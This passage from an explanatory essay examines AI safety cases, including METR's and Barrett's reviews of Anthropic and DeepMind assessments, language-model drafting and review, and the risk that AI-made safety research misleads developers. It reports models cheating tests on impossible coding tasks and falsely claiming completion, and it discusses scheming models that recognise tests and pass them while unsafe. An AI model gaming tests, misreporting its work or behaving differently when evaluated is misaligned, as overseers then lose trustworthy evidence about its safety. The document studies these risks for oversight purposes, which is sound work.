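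Barrett and colleagues say their counter-cases attempt to show only that the safety case doesn't yet justify so strong a conclusion. They don't attempt to show that severe harm will occur, and none of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

### A conclusion that is probably right but not established

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, drew the same distinction in spring 2026 when it reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February. The report covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. One is that AI could automate research and development so quickly that it upsets the balance of power between nations, or enables AI systems with dangerous goals to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for its model Claude Opus 4.6, the most confident of its four ratings.

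METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) traces the argument behind that rating. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treats AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so it took the risk to be very low in every field. Models had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

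METR found several faults in the survey:

- The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 49% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 0.1%.
- Five of the 16 did not give that answer at first. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, but had no similar reason to contact anyone who had misread the question in the reassuring direction.
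- The survey announced that it was a main input for "ruling out" a higher risk level, and one table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thinks this framing may have nudged people towards low estimates.
- METR's earlier trials with software developers made it doubt that people can judge accurately how much AI affects their work.

METR also found gaps in the argument. Anthropic had not shown that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in fields such as biology. And even if people still chose the direction of research, AI systems that did everything else could speed up progress dramatically and create much the same risk.

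Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence, after months of public use, of credible reports that the model had automated any relevant field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed.

The earlier odds formula helps explain how both judgements can be right. Suppose the survey would always give a reassuring result if the risk were very low, and would also give one 90% of the time if it were not (invented figures). A reassuring result then multiplies the odds that the risk is very low by only about 1.11. A reader who is already 95% confident for other reasons ends up at 95.5%. If Anthropic ran the same survey on a stronger model and the reader started at 60%, the same result would raise their confidence to 62.5%.

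Even when a report's conclusion is true, it matters whether the report establishes it, because the developer is likely to use the same method again when the answer is less obvious. METR's strongest evidence came from public use, so it would not have been available before a release. METR notes that its review does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by the time METR finished.

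#### What Anthropic changed

On 27 April METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for two corrections Anthropic was expected to make. Anthropic had written that none of the survey participants thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one had never directly answered the question. The first correction would make that clear. The second would add the word "modest" to the report's description of the software improvements that the survey had asked about.

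Both corrections make the report describe its evidence more accurately, but they add no new evidence. METR still recommends that readers use the original version of its review. For future surveys, it suggested a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also suggested tracking more direct signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently new algorithms use computing power.

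### Criticism from older safety-critical industries

Barrett and colleagues based many of their objections on what engineers expect in fields such as aviation. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply similar expectations to frontier AI safety cases in general. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and they later spread to cars, healthcare and other fields. Engineers in these industries start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain the case until they retire the system.

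Safety cases for frontier AI usually start only after the model is finished. The developer tests it for dangerous abilities and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found none. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because test planes didn't crash. A case that starts at release can easily leave out earlier decisions, such as whether to change the training so that the model learns less about weapons, or whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people can't follow.

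Their other main complaint is that some cases attach evidence to a claim without an argument connecting the two. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence. Readers can't see why that evidence would rule out the risk, or which assumption to question. Barrett and colleagues found the same fault in DeepMind's case.

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers can't rely on the record of safety cases in other safety-critical industries if they adopt the name and leave out the methods. Proponents usually justify AI safety cases by pointing to their long use in those industries. The argument seems right, although the record itself is mixed. A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An official inquiry later condemned that safety case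 as largely a paperwork exercise. Feakins and colleagues call this danger "paper safety".

Developers and government institutes have a partial reply. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute call their cases "sketches" and "templates", so it may be unfair to judge them as finished work. Clymer and colleagues deliberately focused an early proposal on deployment, but noted that developers could adapt it to decisions about continuing training. Anthropic's risk reports go somewhat further by covering the company's safeguards and the models it uses only internally. Anthropic expects to publish a new report every three to six months.

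A stronger reply is that AI developers can't yet meet some of the older standards. Barrett and colleagues say that safety engineers usually have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that nobody knows how to do this by testing alone. To be 95% confident of meeting a target of one failure per billion hours, a developer would need about three billion hours without a failure. A million copies of a model could accumulate those hours in about four months, but the developer would already have deployed them, and a scheming model could behave well the whole time.

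If applied strictly, the standard would probably rule out every current safety case. Feakins and colleagues would presumably answer that this is a reason to gather more evidence during development. That would help, but nobody designs the inner workings of a trained model the way engineers design the parts of a jet engine, so developers can't trace a model's safety to parts they designed. They can more easily adopt the habit of starting early and arguing for each step than the numerical targets.

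### How this compares with journal peer review

| | Journal referees | Barrett and colleagues | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The paper, and sometimes data and code | Published documents and one clarification | The published report, confidential documents and answers from staff |
| Time | Under two hours on average in the BMJ trial | About four person-months | About seven weeks from first documents to final versions |
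| Independence | An editor chooses them | They chose the case and published the result themselves | A separate organisation, under a confidentiality agreement with Anthropic |
| Publication | Reviews often stay private | Public | Public, but Anthropic could have vetoed it |
| Power to block | An editor can reject the paper | None | None over the model's release |

Four person-months is roughly 600 hours, or about 300 times what a BMJ reviewer spent on a paper. Reviewers will struggle to find that much time for every case if language models make safety cases easy to write. The review was also slow compared with the pace of releases. DeepMind meant its case to cover immediate successors to the model for up to four months, and the review took three. By the time Barrett and colleagues published it, in April 2026, the case was almost a year old.

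METR found the missing survey answer because Anthropic had shared details that weren't in the public report. In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) interviewed key employees and read an internal critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team. When METR (2026) reviewed the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer's work, it saw the unredacted report and could judge whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. Barrett's team had no such access, so it often couldn't tell whether DeepMind had skipped an analysis or just hadn't published it.

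However, a reviewer depends on the developer for this kind of access and has to take some of the developer's answers on trust. Giving the developer a veto over publication is worse, because readers who see only favourable reviews can't tell whether the developer suppressed others. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. Anthropic neither used its veto nor redacted anything, and METR wants future agreements to give developers a say only over redactions.

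A reviewer who follows the developer's argument may also miss what the developer overlooked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since raised one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low", because the original report had not considered the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. METR had not reviewed the report's sections on biological and chemical weapons, but even someone who reviewed them carefully might not have thought to ask about platforms the report never mentioned.

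One way around this is for outsiders to make their own assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of rogue AI agents inside AI companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. The companies still controlled access, but METR could decide what to ask.

### Who has to submit to review

Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic needed an outsider's approval to use its model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of its risk reports. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

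Some outside review may become less voluntary. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs, which would let outsiders object before a developer has a finished model it wants to release. Later that month, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for external auditors.

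Some auditors take on an easier task than METR did and check only whether a company followed its own safety procedures. A company could pass such an audit by surveying 16 employees exactly as it had planned, even if the survey could not support the conclusion the company drew from it.

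## Safety cases drafted or reviewed by language models

Barrett's team spent four person-months on a single DeepMind safety case, and older industries produce much longer ones. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, *LLMs as Judges*, 2025). Researchers have therefore tried using language models to draft and review safety cases.

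The experiments in these papers mostly concern conventional systems, such as self-driving software, drones and a pump that gives patients painkillers. They are not evidence about whether AI developers use models to write their own system cards, risk reports or safety cases.

### Drafting a safety case for Baidu Apollo

An early study, *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023), compared 32 safety cases generated by GPT-4 with two reference cases. *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, by Odu, Belle and Wang, gives a more detailed account of one system. Baidu Apollo is open-source self-driving software, and the component they studied predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go.

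The three researchers first wrote a safety case by hand. They worked out how the component could fail, set goals such as preventing collisions at junctions, and turned these into requirements. They then filled in three standard argument templates, and two of them reviewed and corrected the result. Next, they asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to recreate this case five times from a short request and five times with extensive help, which consisted of the combined template, facts about the system, formatting rules and an example from another system.

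| Similarity to the hand-written case (1 = identical) | With template, facts and example | Short request only |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Overlap in wording (BLEU) | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.82 | 0.21 |

The help clearly mattered, although the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Much of it came from the researchers' own hazard analysis and requirements. The model mostly put finished material into a template, which is probably the easiest part of writing a safety case.

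Similarity is also a poor measure of whether a safety case is right. Most similarity measures would rate "the component was tested in rain" and "the component was not tested in rain" as nearly identical. Odu and colleagues asked whether a model could outperform human experts, but their design couldn't show this because it treated the human version as the correct answer.

Baidu's engineers had not reviewed that answer key, and the researchers had assumed that the component showed no erroneous behaviour in operation. One requirement is that predicted positions be accurate to an average of 0.001 metres, which looks implausibly strict for predicting where a pedestrian will be in a few seconds. A draft that repeated this figure would still score higher than one that corrected it. The two reviewers gave the hand-written draft an average score of 1.28, where 1 is the best.

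In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) surveyed 14 works, eight of which tried to measure how well the models did. Some tested models on notation that online manuals explain. Others asked models to reproduce small academic examples that might have been in their training data. They concluded that none of these tests showed an ability that extends to full safety arguments in any field.

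Newer models have probably reduced how much preparation people need to do. Agents can now rerun nearly any published study whose code works, so they could presumably also search a company's test records and collect evidence for a draft. But better models don't fix an evaluation that rewards drafts for resembling an original nobody has verified.

It is also unclear how well results from conventional systems carry over to frontier AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover many of an AI model's capabilities only after training. It proposes a "builder" tool that would update a safety case after each round of design or testing, and a "validator" that outside assessors would use to examine it. Automatic updating would keep the safety case current, but someone would still have to notice when a new capability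 undermines its argument.

### How a model reviews a safety case

Yu and colleagues developed a method for automatically reviewing safety cases written in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links claims ("goals") to arguments and evidence.

1. The researchers convert the diagram into structured text that a model can read.
2. They take four criteria from the notation's standard. A reviewer should be able to follow how the evidence supports each claim. The structure should have no faults, such as circular arguments. The wording should be complete and unambiguous. And the premises should be enough to support the conclusion, with no defeaters that undermine it.
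3. They write predicates for reporting problems. Issue(E, D) gives the label and text of a faulty element, Description explains the fault, and Suggest proposes a remedy. Another predicate links a defeater to the element it challenges.
4. They turn the predicates into prompts that tell the model to work through these steps. One version also includes a sample review.
5. The model rates the safety case from 1 (perfect) to 5 and lists its objections.

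These predicates specify how to report a fault, but the model still has to judge whether there is one, so they are less rigorous than they may sound.

In the safety case for the painkiller pump, DeepSeek-R1 correctly objected that the claim "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" had no supporting evidence, and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash mixed up two claims that had the same label and objected that both lacked support, although one had it.

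Four models produced 960 reviews of four cases. One of the paper's authors scored every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for informativeness (how concrete its explanations are), coherence (how free it is of invented or nonsensical statements) and usefulness to the people developing the case. The table gives average scores for DeepSeek-R1, the best model, when its prompt included a sample review.

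| Review criterion | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the argument | 1.3 | 1.95 | 2.8 |
| Structure | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Completeness and clarity | 1.25 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Sufficiency and defeaters | 1.1 | 2.15 | 3.0 |

The reviews were most informative about defeaters, but the assessor found them only moderately useful there, and an engineer may not need an objection even if it is detailed.

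None of these scores measures whether a review found the errors that matter. A review that clearly explains three trivial faults and misses a fatal one could score well on informativeness and coherence, and the assessor might call it useful. Yu and colleagues say they couldn't calculate a catch rate because no public answer key exists. But they knew that some of the cases had duplicate labels and unsupported claims, so they could have counted how many each model found. They report only that the models consistently found at least half of the duplicates and missed some of the unsupported claims, although an ordinary program could find all of these errors.

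The models' overall ratings were even less informative. Most were close to 3, and agreement among the four models ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models catch around 70% of planted errors in research papers, so they would probably do better on safety cases too. But some of the faults arose because the models criticised references to documents they didn't have, and a stronger model would need those documents as well.

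### Evidence from the wrong conditions

Here is an invented example of a well-structured argument with the wrong evidence. A company wants to show that its self-driving delivery van won't hit pedestrians standing in its path. It plans to use the van all year in a city with snowy winters.

1. The van detects a pedestrian at least 25 metres ahead.
2. At its top speed of 40 km/h, it stops within 25 metres.
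3. So it stops before reaching the pedestrian.

The evidence for step 2 is a log of 500 test stops, the longest of which took 15 metres. The log also records that every test took place in July on a dry track.

The stopping distance is roughly

*s* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*)

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking, *μ* the friction between tyres and road, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With a delay of half a second and a friction of 0.7 on dry asphalt, the van needs about 14.5 metres. On packed snow, where friction might be 0.2, it needs about 37 metres. The conclusion follows from the two premises, and the log is accurate, but step 2 is false for part of the year.

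| Reviewer | What the reviewer could notice | What the reviewer could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Structural check | Every claim has support and nothing is circular, so the case passes | Everything about the weather |
| Language model with the safety case alone | The case covers winter use but mentions no winter tests | Whether the company ran any |
| Language model with the log as well | All the tests were on a dry track in July, and packed snow would more than double the stopping distance | Local conditions that no document describes, such as a steep street that often ices over |
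| Domain expert | The effect of snow, the steep street, and which winter tests would settle the question | A detail deep in a long log that the expert has no time to read |

According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), existing software for assessing safety cases typically reviews their structure and offers limited help with analysing content and evidence.

A model can raise a sensible objection to a safety case even without seeing the logs behind it. When DeepSeek-R1 reviewed a safety case for Baidu Apollo, it objected that two claims relied on the same operational testing logs, which might not support both claims if they didn't cover enough scenarios. Someone with the logs still has to check how many scenarios they cover and whether that is enough for both claims.

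### Models raise doubts and people resolve them

Some researchers therefore use models to propose defeaters and let engineers decide whether each one matters. *CoDefeater* (2024) explored this in two case studies. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports a larger evaluation from the University of Toronto, in which three reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters and eight practitioners used the tool.

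About 52% of the generated defeaters were concrete about what the problem was, where it was and why it mattered. About 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. The practitioners added about 32% of the defeaters to their safety cases. In the user study, only people found about 23% of the defeaters, and only the model found about 30%.

If these percentages refer to a single pool, people and the model both found the remaining 47%, which allows a rough estimate of how many defeaters both missed. Of every 100 defeaters found, the model found 77, and people found 47 of those, or 61%. If people also found 61% of all defeaters, the 70 they found imply a total of about 115, so about 15 were missed for every 100 found. The true number is probably higher, because people and models both tend to find the obvious problems.

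Viger argues that using models to propose defeaters is relatively safe, because an invented defeater makes engineers too cautious, whereas an invented fact in a model's draft argument may make readers too confident. This seems right for any one objection, and it is a good reason to prefer models as critics rather than authors. But a long list of weak objections takes time to work through, and an engineer who has dismissed twenty of them may dismiss the next one too quickly. A short list may also mislead engineers into thinking that little is wrong.

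Recording each decision would help. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on 46 papers to design a standard record. It covers who or what raised a defeater, the conditions in which it applies, why someone accepted or dismissed it, how they resolved it, what risk remains and what should cause people to reopen it. For the van, a card might record that a model raised the doubt after reading the July log, that it applies to snow and ice, and that the company will keep the van off snowy roads until it has run winter tests. If an engineer had dismissed the doubt instead, an auditor could see why.

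Gohar and colleagues warn that without such transparency, developers could game audits and project false confidence. They have tried the cards on two systems but have not yet run user studies. As with Ma's blueprints, a model could fill in plausible cards, so each card's reliability depends on the judgement of the person who signs it.

### Whether a fluent draft makes people search less

Writing a safety case forces people to think about how a system could fail. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, distinguishes between people who produce a good case because they struggled and people who produce one despite struggling. If the struggle makes the case good, a model that removes it also removes some of the benefit. Graydon and Lehman similarly argue that the thinking is the hard part and that nobody can automate it away. They worry that people who supervise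 a model's output will be tempted to take shortcuts, and they note that supervising is a different task from writing and that nobody knows how well people do it.

Experiments in other fields support the worry. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. When an aid that was usually right failed to mention an event, students who had the aid missed it 41% of the time, while students without an aid missed the same events 3% of the time.

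Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

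These numbers don't transfer directly to safety cases. The students and radiologists had to make quick decisions, while a safety reviewer may have weeks and can ask for more evidence. The reviewer also knows that the developer wants the case to succeed. But a radiologist has the whole scan in view, while a fact that undermines a safety case may be in one of 400 other documents. A polished draft would probably make some reviewers search less hard, but nobody can infer from these experiments by how much. A direct test would be to give some engineers a rough human draft of the van's safety case and others a fluent model-written one, then count how many in each group ask about winter.

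Even before language models, people did not search safety cases thoroughly. Yu and colleagues explain that reviewers of long safety cases have to extract the argument from the documents, which can lead them to check the presentation and neglect the content. A model that extracts the argument could give reviewers more time to think about the content.

The order in which reviewers work probably makes a big difference. Barrett's reviewers wrote down their own doubts before discussing them, and other reviewers could do the same before seeing a model's list. The practitioners in Viger's study found generated defeaters especially useful as a sanity check after a first pass. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing models with cheaper aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters. A checklist with the line "Do the test conditions match the conditions of use?" might have been enough to catch the problem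 with the van.

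## Why reviewers may miss errors in AI-made safety research

An engineer who reviews a van's safety case can ask whether it covers winter driving because everyone knows that snow is slippery. People who study advanced AI systems often don't know which conditions matter, and they increasingly leave the studies to AI agents. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues argued that this could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model because of a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if none of the agents tried to deceive anyone.

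### The argument, premise by premise

Several researchers have proposed a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. A developer first confirms that its current agents aren't scheming, then uses them to research the safety of the next generation. If the results are good enough, the developer deploys that generation and uses it to research the one after, handing over more of the work each time.

The plan could fail because the agents sabotage the research. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to make the next generation safe, in which case the developer would at least know. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue roughly as follows:

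1. For each new generation, the developer needs an overall safety assessment, here an estimate of the probability that the model isn't scheming. The developer will deploy the model if the estimated risk is low, so the estimate has to be accurate.
2. Producing the assessment involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. These include interpreting test results and combining results that may all be wrong for the same reason.
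3. Agents that learn these tasks from human feedback will make mistakes that people tend to approve of, so human reviewers will tend to miss them.
4. Such errors are probably harder to spot in AI-made research than in human research.
5. Researchers can't count on later work to expose a mistake, because the developer may deploy a dangerous model first.
6. So agents have to do these tasks well the first time, and nobody yet has a reliable way to train them to.

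The agents in this argument are honest only in the sense that they aren't scheming. They may still cheat on a particular task, for example by rigging a test.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that this failure could happen, but they don't estimate how likely it is. A mistake could also carry forward, because each generation of AI systems supplies the evidence about the next. If, for illustration, each assessment had a 95% chance of being right when all the earlier ones were right, the chance that five in a row were right would be about 77%.

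The fifth premise applies mainly to future models. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that misaligned behaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or do obviously deceptive things. A developer that wrongly clears a current model can probably find and correct the mistake. That would not be true of a model that could hide its intentions and do irreparable harm, and the plan is meant to cover such models eventually.

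### Errors in a single result

Suppose an agent tests whether the next model is honest. It writes 5,000 questions, and the model answers 99% of them honestly. The agent then has to judge how honest the model would be when it could gain a lot by lying. If the people who grade such reports tend to read too much into high scores, the agent learns to write conclusions that are too confident. Reviewers with the same tendency will approve them. Even if the data and code are correct, every report will err in the same direction.

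Research that aims to make models more capable suffers less from this problem, because developers can usually measure what they want. They train a model, test it, and change the training if the score is bad. Safety researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, measurements of a model's internal workings, and experiments on weaker models they have deliberately made misaligned.

For now, people make most of the important judgments. They choose the targets, decide how far results carry over to real use, and put together the overall assessment, sometimes with a method as informal as Anthropic's staff survey. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more of this work, including inventing new measures. People invented PGR, the measure of success in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study. If an agent invents the next such measure and it has a hidden flaw, the flaw will affect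 every later study that tries to improve the score.

Current models make roughly the kind of errors the argument depends on. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), a post from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, adds that models seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that no program can check.

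This is good evidence that models report success on tasks they can't complete. It is weaker evidence for the third premise, because people caught these errors. An impossible coding task is easy to supervise, since anyone who knows it is impossible knows that a claim of success is false.

### Correct results that add up to a wrong conclusion

An assessment can also be badly wrong even when every study in it is right. Suppose researchers run ten studies of a new model and it passes all ten. A safe model would pass each study with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3, so one pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 3. If the studies are independent, ten passes multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049. Someone who began with even odds would end up 99.998% confident that the model is safe.

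But suppose the figure of 0.3 depends on an assumption that all ten studies share, such as that the model can't tell a test from real use. If the assumption is false, an unsafe model behaves well in every test and passes each study with probability 0.9, exactly as a safe one would. Say there is a 20% chance that the assumption is false. The probability that an unsafe model passes all ten is then

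0.8 × 0.3^10 + 0.2 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.07

Nearly all of this probability comes from the second term. A safe model passes all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35, which is only five times as high. The ten passes therefore multiply the odds that the model is safe by about 5, so someone who began with even odds should be about 83% confident that it is safe.

For *k* passes and a probability ε that the assumption fails, the factor is

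1 / [(1 − ε)/3^*k* + ε]

This can never exceed 1/ε, however many studies there are.

| Studies passed | Confidence if the assumption is taken for granted | Confidence with a 20% chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 68% |
| 2 | 90% | 78% |
| 3 | 96% | 81% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 83% |
| 10 | 99.998% | 83% |

After about three studies, more studies of the same kind add very little confidence. Testing the assumption adds much more. If researchers could reduce the chance that the assumption fails from 20% to 2%, the same ten passes would justify 98% confidence.

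A perfect record on safety tests should make people more suspicious of the assumption that an unsafe model can't recognise the tests. Suppose the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and there is a 20% chance that the assumption is false. Ten passes in ten tests raise that chance to 33%, because if the assumption is false, even an unsafe model would be expected to pass every test.

The relevant ε is the chance that the assumption fails if the model is unsafe, and unsafe models might be especially good at recognising tests. If ε is 50%, ten passes only double the odds that the model is safe, raising confidence in its safety from 50% to 67%.

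Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which ten papers all assume the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. They trace such correlations to the agents' shared weights and training, the human reviewers' shared biases, and the studies' shared methods and concepts. Some connections are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique to examine a model's internal workings, but others are hidden.

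Reviewers who compare papers two at a time may miss a connection among their errors. Suppose three papers each have an even chance of being wrong, and the number of wrong papers is always odd. Any two papers look independent, but all three are wrong a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth if all three were independent.

The connections between studies can also change suddenly. Many studies might reasonably assume that a model can't manipulate its own training to protect its goals. If a new model learns to do this, all of those studies fail at once.

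### Whether AI errors are harder to spot than human ones

Human research also has correlated errors and unjustified conclusions. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect these problems to be worse when AI agents do the research. Each reason is based on something already observed, but its implications for safety research are still largely predictions.

| Reason | Observed so far | Still a prediction |
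|---|---|---|
| Optimisation for approval | Models sometimes cheat or claim success on tasks they can't do | The errors that remain will be the ones reviewers miss |
| Unfamiliar mistakes | Models can recognise who wrote a text from clues that people overlook | Reviewers will miss more of these mistakes than of human ones |
| Correlated research | AI reviewers from different developers miss many of the same planted errors | Safety studies by AI agents will fail together more often than human studies do |
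| Volume | Agents produce papers faster than people can review them | Assessments will rest on too many papers for anyone to trace the connections |
| Arguments people can't follow | Specialists find some AI-written proofs very hard to learn from | Making superintelligence safe will depend on arguments that nobody can evaluate |

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of an AI agent's errors after it is trained to avoid the ones they caught before. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74 in total. If training removes only those errors, the agent's next batch of papers contains 26. Reviewers catch only about nine of these, or 35%, because 18 of the 26 are subtle.

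The review has become much less informative, as Bowkis and colleagues predict, but the research has improved, so about 17 errors now get through, compared with 26 before. Reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of errors without more errors surviving. For more to get through, the agent would have to write more papers or learn new ways of seeming right, both of which are plausible.

To illustrate an unfamiliar mistake, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the file's purpose to the model under test. They think a human researcher is unlikely to do this, though a hurried one might. Once someone notices such a mistake, a short program can check every later study for it. A clue that only models notice is more worrying, because reviewers wouldn't know what to look for.

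The best-supported reason is that AI systems may make correlated errors. All the AI models that Nguyen and colleagues pooled as reviewers missed some of the same planted errors. But those models were reviewing papers, and the argument is about models that produce them. Human scientists also share assumptions, as the physicists who believed in the aether did, and these figures don't show whether AI systems share errors more often than human scientists do.

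A large volume of AI-made research makes the other problems worse. Ten papers form 45 pairs that might share a flaw, while 1,000 papers form 499,500. Reviewers may also feel pressure to read quickly, and Bowkis and colleagues support this concern with research on automation bias. However, the safety assessments that METR and Barrett's team reviewed were short enough for a few people to examine closely. Volume will become a serious problem only if developers start to base their conclusions on much more AI-made evidence.

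The fifth and most speculative reason is that agents might rely on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, also treats supervising work too complex for people to follow as a problem that researchers have barely encountered so far.

This would also less clearly produce undetected errors, because a developer can notice that nobody understands an argument and refuse to rely on it. The developer would then know it has no solution, which is a failure Bowkis and colleagues set aside. Their concern applies here only if the developer accepts the argument anyway, perhaps because a competitor is about to release a similar model.

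### How much of safety research is ordinary science

The most developed case for optimism predates the paper. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, asked in April 2025 whether people could safely automate alignment research. He sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- Some work has a number to improve, such as a model's rate of deception on a test.
- Ordinary science involves fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. But people can test an interpretation by deriving predictions from it and running more experiments, and in some fields they can also check the mathematics.
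- For conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much forecasting of the distant future, people can only think and argue about it, and they never get to see the answer.

Carlsmith places much alignment research in the middle group. People have a good record of evaluating physics and biology, even though both require plenty of judgement, so he expects them to evaluate this kind of safety research reasonably well. Even a conceptual advance like Einstein's theory of relativity can belong in this group, because it made predictions that people could test.

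Carlsmith also thinks the target is easier than it may appear. The agents only have to match the best human researchers, so nobody has to evaluate superhuman work at first. Anyone who believes people could solve the problem unaided must already believe people can recognise good safety research. He grants, however, that researchers usually have reason to think a colleague is trying to get the right answer, and they may lack that evidence about an AI system.

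Companies that want AI to design drugs or write business strategies will also struggle to evaluate its work, so many people will have a financial reason to solve the problem. Carlsmith would then build on the first successes. If agents can do empirical research well, they can run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise AI systems and read their internal workings. The results would help people decide how far to trust the agents with conceptual research.

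Jan Leike told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2023 that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that Claude now writes almost all of his team's research code at Anthropic and does most of the transcript reading. He expects further automation to come gradually, which would let developers adapt their safeguards as it happens. He adds that fuzzy tasks, such as judging what is worth studying, may turn out to be the bottleneck.

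Carlsmith's reply is strong against the claim that AI-made research will be full of errors nobody can find, but weaker against the claim about combining results, which he largely concedes. He describes a safety case as at least partly conceptual, because someone has to turn many kinds of empirical evidence into one accurate estimate of risk. In the example of the ten studies, ordinary science might establish that the model passed each one. Whether the model could recognise the tests is also partly an empirical question, but someone eventually has to quantify the remaining doubt.

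The disagreement is therefore mostly about who does that conceptual work, and when. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of it themselves to reach agents that match top researchers. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the later stage, when agents put the assessments together. The reviews of existing safety cases partly support each side. Outsiders took only a few months to find serious gaps between evidence and conclusion, so people can judge such arguments. But the developers' own experts had published the arguments with those gaps.

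### Why good test results need an argument of their own

Carlsmith's optimism depends on being able to check AI-made work by experiment. Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, had already examined the limits of this in *Automation collapse* (2024), which describes three ways of using AI to develop safety methods:

- People design the method and AI systems fill in details. For example, people decide to label the parts of a model's internal workings, and a language model writes the labels.
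- AI systems invent the method, and people judge it by how the resulting models do on tests.
- AI systems invent the method, and people also examine the reasoning behind it.

People who rely on test results, as in the second approach, need a reason to think that an unsafe model would fail the tests, even though this approach seems to avoid the need to understand what the AI systems did. That reason has to cover the whole arrangement, including the agent that searches for methods, the environment it works in and the tests used on the outcome. If people have such a reason, they have in effect designed a safety method themselves and left the details to AI, so the second approach becomes the first, which is the "collapse" in the title.

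The collapse isn't necessarily bad, because automation might still make research much faster. But the arrangement then needs its own safety case, which people should try to write before they start. Anthropic's automated researchers, for instance, worked largely in this second way, so confidence in the winning methods depends on an argument that the benchmarks would have exposed a bad method.

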